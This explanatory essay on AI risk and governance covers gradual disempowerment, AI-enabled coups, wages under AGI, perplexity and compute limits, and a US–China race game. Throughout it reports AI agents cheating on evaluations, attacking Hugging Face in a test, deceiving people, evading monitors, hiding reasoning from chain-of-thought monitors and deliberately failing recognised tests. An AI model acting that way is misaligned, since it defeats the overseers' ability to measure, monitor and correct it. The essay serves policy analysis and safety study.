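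The same record can support the opposite conclusion, because the models are becoming more dangerous when they fail. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated company network in which the testers had not planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face, never managed to break in. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before a technical fault stopped its last attempt, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as OpenAI had in July.

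Other companies' models have misbehaved too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, and The Decoder writes that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

A falling rate of cheating makes the world safer only if it outpaces growth in the number of agents and in the harm each could do. If cheating becomes ten times rarer while companies run ten times as many agents, the number of incidents stays the same, and stronger agents can make each one worse. Nobody has published figures that show whether cheating is falling fast enough.

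The optimistic evidence is also strongest for agents whose reasoning people can read. In July the agents were trying to deceive an automatic scorer, and they wrote down what they were doing where people could see it. A model trying to deceive its human overseers would have reason to hide its thoughts as well. Neither OpenAI's faster alarms nor Gray Swan's cheating rates show how often developers would catch such a model.

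## What happens to societies if AI obeys but outperforms people

Even if developers solve these problems and every AI system does what its owner intends, people could still lose their influence over society. This might happen gradually, as companies and governments come to need people less, or quickly, if a small group uses obedient AI to seize power.

### How people could lose influence without a revolt

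Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the slow version in six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's work and thinking.
3. If AI does that work and thinking better or more cheaply, the need disappears, and votes and purchases lose some of their force too.
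4. These systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI could pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. When one system stops serving people, it can pull the others along.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or influence decisions, perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

Being needed protects people, though they rarely notice because no large society has ever managed without them. An employer raises wages when staff might leave. A government that mistreats its people risks strikes, emigration and mutiny. Culture also depends on people, because ideas spread only if people give them attention and pass them on, so an ideology that ruined all its followers would soon run out of them. If AI systems wrote most of what people read and also passed ideas to one another, an idea could spread widely even if it harmed people.

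Today, people can often use one system to correct another, as when voters pass laws against abusive employers. That gets harder if all these systems weaken together. For example, an AI company that grew rich by replacing office workers could lobby for looser rules, and the government would have reason to listen because the company would pay much of the country's tax. Voters would get much of their news and advice from the company's chatbots, so they might come to see the change as normal even if nobody set out to persuade them. Looser rules would then let the company replace more workers.

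Societies could drift away from human values without anyone planning it. A hospital might replace its billing staff with AI because a rival cut costs that way, and a minister might rely on AI because its forecasts are better. Each choice may be sensible, and whoever refuses falls behind. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably compete against teams of people and AI assistants before they compete against AI alone. If those teams are more efficient but their work no longer reflects human values, the drift could begin while people still hold the jobs.

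The weakest part of the argument is the claim that people could not reverse the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual accounts generally assume uninterrupted technological progress. Yet voters who were losing their jobs might well interrupt it, and a slow decline would give them many elections in which to try. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as an existential catastrophe only if people lose their influence and permanently lack any realistic way to regain it. A country where AI did nearly all the work but voters could still change the rules would not meet this definition.

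### A state that lives on AI

AI could change a government's incentives. Suppose a country's workers earn $2 trillion a year and the government taxes wages at 30%. AI then takes over most of the work. Wages fall to $0.5 trillion, and AI companies make $5 trillion in profit, which the government also taxes at 30%.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue | $600 billion | $1,650 billion |
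| Revenue lost if a tenth of wages disappear in strikes | $60 billion (10%) | $15 billion (0.9%) |
| Revenue lost if a tenth of AI profits move abroad | none | $150 billion (9%) |
| Extra revenue from schooling that raises wages by 5% | $30 billion | $7.5 billion |

The government is nearly three times as rich, so it could easily treat its citizens better than before. But it has much less to lose by ignoring them. Schooling that costs $20 billion a year would once have paid for itself but would now lose money.

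Some governments already live on income that depends little on their citizens' work. *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner) traces the idea of the "rentier state" to Hossein Mahdavy's 1970 essay on Iran. Mahdavy observed that a government with enough oil money can grow without taxing its citizens, and can afford to bribe or coerce its opponents. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares income from AI to income from oil.

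Research on oil supports part of the comparison. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. When he wrote, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. The effect may be reversible. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* found that 15 years after a country's oil output peaked, its democracy score had risen by about nine percentage points relative to the trend.

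Results are mixed for countries that were already democracies, and some studies find that oil money makes them more stable. Norway, which Drago and Laine count as a rentier state, is still a democracy. Some researchers doubt the whole pattern. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) found no such effect in data going back to 1800, though Ross thinks the effect emerged only after the 1970s. Smith and Waldner argue that it occurs overwhelmingly in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula.

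The oil evidence therefore gives established democracies some hope, and people living under dictators very little. It may understate the danger from AI, because even the richest oil state needs people as soldiers, police and officials. But it may overstate the danger in another respect, because competition among AI companies could push down their profits and pass more of the gains to customers.

### Seizing power with obedient AI

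Soldiers and officials can refuse to obey. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, troops entered the parliament building, but many held back from using force, and lawmakers voted against the decree within hours.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI better than top human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking could remove this obstacle in three ways:

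- A leader could replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
- Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty that others would struggle to detect.
- A few people could keep the most powerful AI for themselves and use it to plan and carry out a takeover.

"AI-Enabled Coups" describes heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the most likely plotters, and says a coup could happen even in established democracies. A plotter would still need physical force, so the danger depends on how much armies and police come to rely on robots and drones, as well as on how intelligent AI becomes.

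Better alignment makes a loyal AI army easier to build, since a perfectly obedient drone would fire on protesters if its commander ordered it to. Developers could train military AI to refuse illegal orders, but someone would have to decide which orders are illegal, and commanders would lose some control over machines that sometimes defy them. Developers might have to accept less obedient AI to stop some people from dominating others.

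Audits could help find secret loyalties, but Anthropic's experiment with a planted goal suggests that auditors would need access to a model's internals or training data.

To prevent a monopoly on powerful AI, Davidson and colleagues want developers to share their strongest systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Sharing adds risk, because each additional party with access could misuse the system or let someone steal it. Several competing institutions under public oversight might be a reasonable compromise between one owner and general release.

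### Whether comparative advantage would protect workers

Economists have a well-known reply to fears of mass unemployment, based on the principle of comparative advantage. People can keep working even if AI is better at everything, because AI is more valuable in some jobs than in others.

In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith gives an example in which a unit of computing power can provide either an hour of medical care worth $1,000 or engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor provides care worth only $200 an hour, but hiring the human still makes sense because using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering.

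That keeps the doctor employed, but the pay depends on the price of AI. The doctor does a fifth as much as the AI in an hour, so once patients can buy AI care, nobody will pay the doctor more than a fifth of the AI's hourly price. A doctor who needs $10 an hour to live can't earn enough once AI care costs less than $50 an hour.

| Price of one hour of AI | Most the doctor can earn per hour | Enough to live on? |
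|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $200 | Yes |
| $1,000 | $200 | Yes |
| $100 | $20 | Yes |
| $50 | $10 | Barely |
| $20 | $4 | No |

If the doctor trails AI by more in engineering than in medicine, medicine remains the doctor's comparative advantage in every row. But having a comparative advantage doesn't prevent starvation wages.

Smith accepts that good jobs are possible but not guaranteed. He thinks they would survive if something limited the supply of AI without limiting people, as a shortage of compute would. He also argues that a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for AI, which would keep its price up. He worries more that AI companies might bid up the price of energy and land until people could not afford food. In the table, that would raise the $10 the doctor needs.

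*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar result with a general model of an economy that has AGI and ever more compute. In the model, pay can't exceed the value of the compute needed to do the same work. Output keeps growing with compute, but wages stop growing, so labor's share of income falls towards zero. If computers could do 99 times as much work as all people together, workers would receive at most 1% of income.

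Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages would be higher than before AI. He reasons that workers could always withdraw to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so a competitive market must pay them, as a group, at least that much. But they would need land and energy there, and AI companies might outbid them for both. Restrepo, who advises Anthropic on economics, acknowledges that the proof fails if such resources are scarce, although he expects AI to help expand their supply. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, add that he compares full automation with none, so workers might still lose in moving from today's partial automation to full automation.

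Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, by Matthew Barnett, examines what happens when resources are scarce. It uses a standard formula:

wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

Here L is the amount of labor, including AI, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. The numbers a and b measure how much labor and capital contribute to output. Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 coming from a fixed supply of land. If AI multiplies labor by 100 and nothing else changes, a wage of $30 an hour falls to $4.75. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage falls only to about $19, and a 58% increase in A would restore it to $30.

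AI might well improve technology by that much, so wages could rise for years. Barnett expects them to fall later, when invention slows near its physical limits but the number of AI workers keeps growing. In January 2025, he guessed that wages had a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within a century. Those odds are his personal judgment, not a result of the formula.

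Some customers may pay extra to have a person do the work. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* argues that people and AI are imperfect substitutes, and that the owners of AI will spend some of their gains on human services. That is plausible for live music or sport. But a large part of the population would then depend on the tastes of the rich, unless ownership of AI were widespread.

### What employment figures can show so far

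Early studies found that AI had small or uneven effects on the job market. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours in 11 occupations exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found, in American payroll records, a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. The two results are compatible, since companies may stop hiring beginners before they cut anyone's pay.

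Cost can also delay adoption. Thompson and colleagues cite a study that estimated people would remain cheaper for decades at many tasks computer vision could already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. That fits the slow adoption Narayanan and Kapoor expect in *AI as Normal Technology*. A general model might spread faster than specialized vision systems, because a company that already pays for it can give it new tasks at little extra cost. Anthropic's rapid handover of its own research to Claude is one example.

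These figures are of very little use for predicting the effects of superintelligence, because they describe AI that can still replace only parts of most jobs. In Restrepo's model, if AI's capabilities rather than compute limit automation, a worker's wage can rise as AI takes over some tasks, then drop suddenly when it can do the last one. Pay and employment could therefore stay healthy until shortly before a collapse. If compute is the limit instead, wages adjust gradually and governments have more time to respond.

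### Ownership, taxes and political rights

Low wages need not make people poor if they have other income. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. If the country in the earlier example had 100 million residents and the public owned a fifth of its AI companies, each resident's share of the profits would be $10,000 a year before tax.

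Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. Public ownership of AI could fund similar payments, but politicians could cut them. Alaska's governor cut the dividend by about half in 2016, when oil revenue was low. Giving citizens their own shares would make the income harder to take away, although poorer people might sell theirs early.

Taxes on AI can raise the same money. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue progressively, which could also slow the replacement of workers. Smith proposes limiting or taxing AI's use of energy and land if it threatens people's supply. But a government that depends on AI taxes has a reason to protect the companies that pay them. Taxes therefore do more to protect people's incomes than their political power, and paying the money directly to citizens would only partly change that.

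Votes can protect people whose work nobody needs. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies support them, partly because they vote. This precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because most workers expect to become pensioners and so have a reason to defend pensions. If nearly everyone depended on public payments, the few people who owned AI would have no similar reason to defend those payments. Thompson and colleagues warn that extreme inequality could give those owners overwhelming political power. It would be safer to create public stakes in AI and legal rights before that happens, while workers can still bargain.

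Laws also need people or machines to enforce them. AI officials might apply the law more faithfully than human ones, or they might do whatever a president tells them. Davidson and colleagues want governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI and to oversee frontier projects more closely. A country might, for example, forbid AI to authorize force against citizens and give courts and the legislature AI systems that the executive does not control.

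Kulveit and colleagues also propose human oversight of important decisions, but a government that waits for human approval may fall behind a rival that does not. Oversight would achieve little if people could no longer understand even a perfectly aligned system, as Altman and Brockman fear.

AI could instead strengthen citizens. Drago and Laine favor stronger democratic institutions and AI that makes people more productive rather than replacing them. An assistant that read every bill and explained its likely effects could help voters resist lobbyists, if it worked for the voters rather than for the company that built it. Such an assistant would do less to preserve people's economic bargaining power. In chess, for example, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone for some years after computers overtook the best players. But the programs kept improving, and the human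 partner now adds little or nothing.

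## How a limit on AI capability would be measured

Many of the safeguards against losing control of AI, or losing influence to it, assume someone can tell when AI has become too capable. The 2023 open letter gave no way to measure "more powerful than GPT-4", and Altman and Brockman's successive thresholds would have the same problem until companies or governments chose a measure.

Whoever sets the limit would have to choose the measure before a company built the model, because otherwise the company could pick a measure its model happened to pass. The result also has to arrive early. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a measurement made just before a product launch would have come too late. And the measure has to be hard to manipulate, since a company might have to shelve a model that cost billions of dollars if it exceeded the limit.

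### Loss and perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that companies should compare their models by how well they predict text after pretraining, and base shared safety standards partly on the result. AI researchers already use this measure every day.

To measure this, researchers take a text that the model has not seen and split it into tokens, which are words or word fragments. At each point the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the researchers record the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next. Pretraining loss is the average of minus the logarithm of p over all n tokens, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

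loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose the text begins "She poured the tea" and continues "into the blue cup". A model gives "into", "the" and "cup" a probability of 1/2 each, but gives "blue" only 1/32. The four values of −ln p are 0.69, 0.69, 3.47 and 0.69, so the loss, which is their average, is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. This is equivalent, on average, to choosing among four equally likely words at each step. A better model would have a lower loss, but no model could reach zero on this text, because the words before "blue" don't reveal the cup's color.

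OpenAI has tracked the score privately since at least 2019, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026). Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has calculated the score using internal computer code kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists several of the values Pachocki released.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
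|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

The published values are logarithms of perplexity, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) confirms. Perplexity itself can never be below 1, so a figure of 0.76 has to be a logarithm. The last two columns assume natural logarithms, which AI software normally uses for this kind of loss. If the logarithms were base 2, GPT-3.5's perplexity would be 1.99 and the mathematical model's 1.69, but the models would stay in the same order.

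### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. After the first limit, developers would set further ones in the same way. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, quotes the passage and adds that several OpenAI employees quickly said it was not yet a specific proposal.

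There is good reason to link this score to monitoring, because models with lower perplexity reason better without writing anything down, as Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). A model that can plan an attack without writing out its reasoning leaves less for a monitor to read. The researchers also found that reinforcement learning can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. A limit on pretraining loss would not prevent this.

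Loss also has practical advantages. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and Kaplan of Anthropic says it helps forecast how strong a model will be. A model's ability to recognize tests is also less likely to distort the measurement, because researchers read the model's probabilities directly instead of relying on how it behaves.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where perplexity is close to 2. Models may reach that range soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, in which case companies that wanted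 a limit there would have to agree on it quickly.

The acceleration may be partly an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord suspects this. OpenAI admits that it used a small amount of test text, and it changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz doubts that these measurement issues explain the curve.

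A larger difficulty is that nobody can tell from a model's loss which abilities it will have. Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale, and Pachocki says he does not know what will emerge between 0.68 and 0.70. Nobody knows how low loss can go either, because part of any text is unpredictable. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be a reasonable point to stop and examine the model, but there is no evidence that a model at 0.71 is safe.

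### Comparing companies, and cheating

Each company currently measures loss on its own text, in its own tokens. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan warns that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves can be compared. Manheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token.

The way a document is split into tokens can have a large effect on the loss. Two models that predict a document equally well might each have values of −ln p that add up to 1,000. If one company's method splits the document into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,250, the first model has a loss of 1.0 and the second a loss of 0.8. That gap is almost as wide as the one between GPT-3.5 and the model that began producing major results in mathematics.

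Testers can fix this fairly easily by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens, and by using the same secret text for every company. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an outside body could put together such a text without much trouble (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues describe a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it gives a probability of zero to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite. An auditor would notice that at once, but a company could be subtler. If it trained a model to give one correct token in every hundred a probability of only one in a million, the loss would rise by nearly 0.14. A model with a loss of 0.68 would then measure about 0.82, though it might be almost as useful as before.

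Auditors could look for such tricks by inspecting the training text and methods, or by briefly retraining a copy of the model to see whether its loss fell suspiciously fast. Larsen and colleagues warn that some cases would be unclear. For example, a company might have honest reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, even if this made its ordinary loss worse. Manheim still thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, which may be right, but only if someone other than the company measures it.

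### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan answered Pachocki on December 4, 2026. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve, but raised three objections to using loss as the basis for a limit:

1. Loss misses whatever a model learns in reinforcement learning.
2. A company can move the number by changing its mix of training text or the format of the test.
3. A cap on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

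Kaplan supports the first objection with figures for models with nearly equal loss but different capability. The Japanese news site oaoage gives these figures in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index works like an exam in which candidates answer different questions. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability on one scale, so it can score a model that has not been run on every benchmark.

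| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason step by step, mostly through reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

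OpenAI's curve also supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. If companies had answered the 2023 letter by agreeing never to go much below GPT-4's loss, OpenAI could probably still have built GPT-5.2. The limit would have more effect today, because loss began to fall quickly again with GPT-5.3.

The third objection is that reinforcement learning rewards high scores, however a model obtains them. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) connects this to research that Anthropic published in November 2025, in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack likewise found that training had rewarded complex cheating. Still, companies already use as much reinforcement learning as they find profitable, so a cap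 on loss would make the danger worse only to the extent that it moved more money and staff into reinforcement learning.

### How much a limit on loss would slow progress

Vladimir Ivanov, working at the AI safety group Aether, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. The study covers 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, all with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run them.

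Ivanov measured each model's loss before reinforcement learning, adjusting for differences in tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's capability score from this loss and its release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

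If the same were true of frontier companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. That would be a substantial slowdown, but it would only roughly cancel the doubling in speed that METR estimates has already happened at Anthropic.

Ivanov is not sure that the result applies to frontier companies. The developers in the sample were free to improve pretraining, whereas developers under a cap would put all their effort into other methods and might progress faster than the 52% figure implies. The sample is also small, and Ivanov left out one large model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it did not fit on the available machine. Ord had objected that OpenAI tests its models on code, which newer models see more of in training, but Ivanov got similar results with code, web pages and other text.

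A limit would also not stop researchers from discovering better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues call the unused discoveries an "overhang". If a company spent a year at the limit and found methods that made pretraining five times as efficient, it could use them in its first model after the limit ended. A rival that stole the methods could use them immediately. Lorica (2026) lists this among the main problems with limiting pretraining in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

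Larsen and colleagues still favor a cap, even a simple one in which companies agree not to train models with lower loss for the next few months. They argue that a delay followed by some catching up is usually better than no delay, and that companies could add restrictions once they had a working standard. But they think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. In that case, a cap on loss would come too late to prevent recursive self-improvement.

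### Compute thresholds

A government could instead limit the computing power used to train a model, which is simple to calculate. Suppose a company trains a model for 100 days on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. Training then takes about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. The company has to plan all of this before it starts, so a regulator can apply the limit before the model exists. Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide, which is why Scher and colleagues based their draft treaty on computing power.

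A fixed compute threshold allows more capable models as algorithms improve. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result each year, then after three years a company can stay under the threshold and build a model that would once have taken eight times as much compute. The regulator could lower the threshold every year, but would need to know how fast algorithms were improving, and companies keep that secret. A model's loss reflects these gains automatically. One METR employee, quoted by Mowshowitz, prefers loss to compute as a measure because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

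A compute limit can cover a company's research as well as single models. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit the total compute that a company uses to make AI more capable, but let it use the rest for safety work or serving customers. This would reduce the overhang, because researchers also need compute to discover better methods. Under a formula that weights labor and experiments equally, halving the compute for experiments cuts research output by 29%. If AI does all the research labor and the company must halve that labor too, output falls by half.

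The hard part is deciding which work counts toward the limit. A company could describe almost any experiment as safety research, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Westover and Sheffield would therefore count doubtful cases as capability work and exempt only narrow categories. The simplest rule, counting everything a company does, would avoid disputes over classification but would also penalize safety research.

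### Capability tests

Tests of what a model can do are the most direct measure. A law could forbid companies to deploy a model that can break into well-protected networks without help, and testers could check for this ability on a simulated network, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. Unlike loss or compute, such a test measures the dangerous ability itself, and it reflects everything the model has learned, including through reinforcement learning.

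A test of capability needs a finished model, or one far along in training. The result also depends on how hard the testers try, because a model that fails with simple instructions may succeed with better tools or more time. A model that recognized the test might also fail on purpose, which is easy to do. Testers can retrain a copy of the model to bring out hidden skill, but they can't be sure of finding all of it.

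Difficult tests are also running out. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its abilities, and therefore its risks, stay below some level. A test can show that only if the model fails part of it, because a perfect score doesn't reveal how much more the model can do. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that METR is also finding it harder to measure the skills a model needs for AI research.

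Testers could use problems that no person has solved, such as open questions in mathematics. These can't run out the way solved problems can, and a model can't have memorized the answers. However, nobody knows in advance how hard an unsolved problem is, so a limit based on one would be arbitrary. A model might also solve none of them and still be very good at hacking.

### Combining the measures

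Since each measure misses something important, Kaplan proposes to use several:

- a model's overall capability after all its training
- its ability to evade monitoring
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic would share its data with OpenAI and other companies. Evaluators embedded in the companies would provide an outside check, which Pachocki's essay does not mention.

A capability index taken after training would have shown the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Measuring how well a model evades oversight would show directly whether people were becoming less able to supervise it, while training loss gives only an indirect warning. Tracking the speed of research matters because a company could keep every released model under a limit while its internal research advanced rapidly.

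Kaplan asks how much AI speeds up research, which is more informative than how much of the research it does. Anthropic has reported that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research, but a company could lower that share without slowing its research by having an employee sign off on every plan. The speed of research is harder to disguise but also harder to measure. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from well below a doubling to well above it. If the law had set a limit of twice the old speed, Anthropic and its critics could both have claimed that METR's figures supported them.

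Companies would also need a rule for when the measures disagree. If crossing any one limit meant stopping, a noisy result could halt a harmless project. But if a company had to stop only after crossing all of them, it could keep going by manipulating the easiest measure to stay under its limit. A sensible compromise would be to require an outside review whenever any one limit was crossed, and to bar the company from training or using a stronger model until the review was over.

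Deciding when companies may continue could be harder than deciding when they should stop. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming would be safe. Pachocki's milestone of a better monitor could at least be tested. Evaluators could train some models to cheat or pursue hidden goals, mix them with ordinary models, and require the monitor to find nearly all the misbehaving ones. But they could run this test only on models below the limit, and the monitor would then have to work on models above it.

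## Whether rival companies and countries would keep to a limit

Even a limit that everyone can measure will fail if companies or governments expect to gain by breaking it. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk, who started an AI company soon after calling for a pause, has indicated that he is in the race because he believes it would happen without him. A government that fears superintelligence could reason the same way about its rivals.

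### The race as a game

Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back, and each scores the possible outcomes from 0 to 100. Getting there first is worth 100. Coming second is worth 20, because the winner would dominate. If both hold back, each gets 70, since it stays independent but goes without any benefits superintelligence could bring. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so racing is worth 60 on average. In the table, the US score comes first.

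| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 70, 70 | 20, 100 |
| **US races** | 100, 20 | 60, 60 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 100 by racing and 70 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 60 by racing and 20 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 60, when both would have got 70 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises alone can't solve it, because each side would gain by breaking its promise.

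The game's payoffs change if both governments believe that superintelligence might kill everyone, no matter who builds it. If they put that risk at 40% and value everyone's death at 0, every outcome in which somebody races loses 40% of its value.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 70, 70 | 12, 60 |
| **US races** | 60, 12 | 36, 36 |

Racing against a rival that holds back now scores only 60, so neither side would want to break a working agreement. With these scores, that is true whenever the risk is above 30%. But if China races anyway, the United States still does better by racing too, because it faces the danger either way. This is an assurance game, in which each side wants to hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same. Here the United States would need to be at least 71% sure that China would hold back, or 35% sure if the risk were 60%.

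The United States and China would keep to a limit only if both believed in the danger. If China thought the risk was zero, it would race whatever the United States did, and the United States would then race too, however high it thought the risk was. It would hold back only if a second racer made disaster much more likely, for instance because both sides skipped safety tests. If one racer created a 40% risk of disaster, joining in would stop being worthwhile if it pushed the risk above 80%.

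Reliable verification can make holding back the better choice even if neither side fears a catastrophe. Suppose each country could detect cheating early enough to join the race on equal terms. A cheater would then get 60 if the other side noticed and 100 if it did not, so cheating would be worse than holding back if the chance of detection was above 75%.

Fear and verification also reinforce each other. Neither a 20% risk of catastrophe nor a 50% chance of detection would deter a cheater by itself, since cheating would be worth 80 in both cases. Together they would deter cheating by reducing its value to 64. An agreement could therefore work even if inspections were imperfect and governments were much less worried than Yudkowsky and Soares.

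The scores are invented, and real governments might disagree about all of them. A leader who thought that coming second meant being conquered would demand far more certainty that rivals would keep to a limit than one who thought it meant having to buy American software.

Companies play a similar game with more players. If a company had to be 71% sure that none of its five main rivals would race, it would have to be about 93% sure of each one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, lets the company adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That is a reasonable response to the incentives, but one careless company could loosen the rules at others. A government can solve this problem at home by punishing companies that break a limit, but no authority can punish the United States or China in the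 same way, so the agreement between them is the harder part.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modeled teams that can trade safety for speed, and found that the danger can grow when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team that learns it is only slightly behind has a reason to take risks. Inspectors should therefore report whether a rival is keeping to the limit, but reveal as little as possible about how close it is to a breakthrough.

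### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues have drafted a full treaty to halt progress toward superintelligence, which they define as AI with enough superhuman ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". A system that outperformed every scientist but could not do this would not meet their definition. The treaty would still cover it, because they would treat any unauthorized work beyond the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

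Most of the limits concern compute, which they count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
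| Connecting chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the last rule would leave nearly all individuals and many small firms alone. The training limits are much stricter. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the threshold for the ban. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit so low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need.

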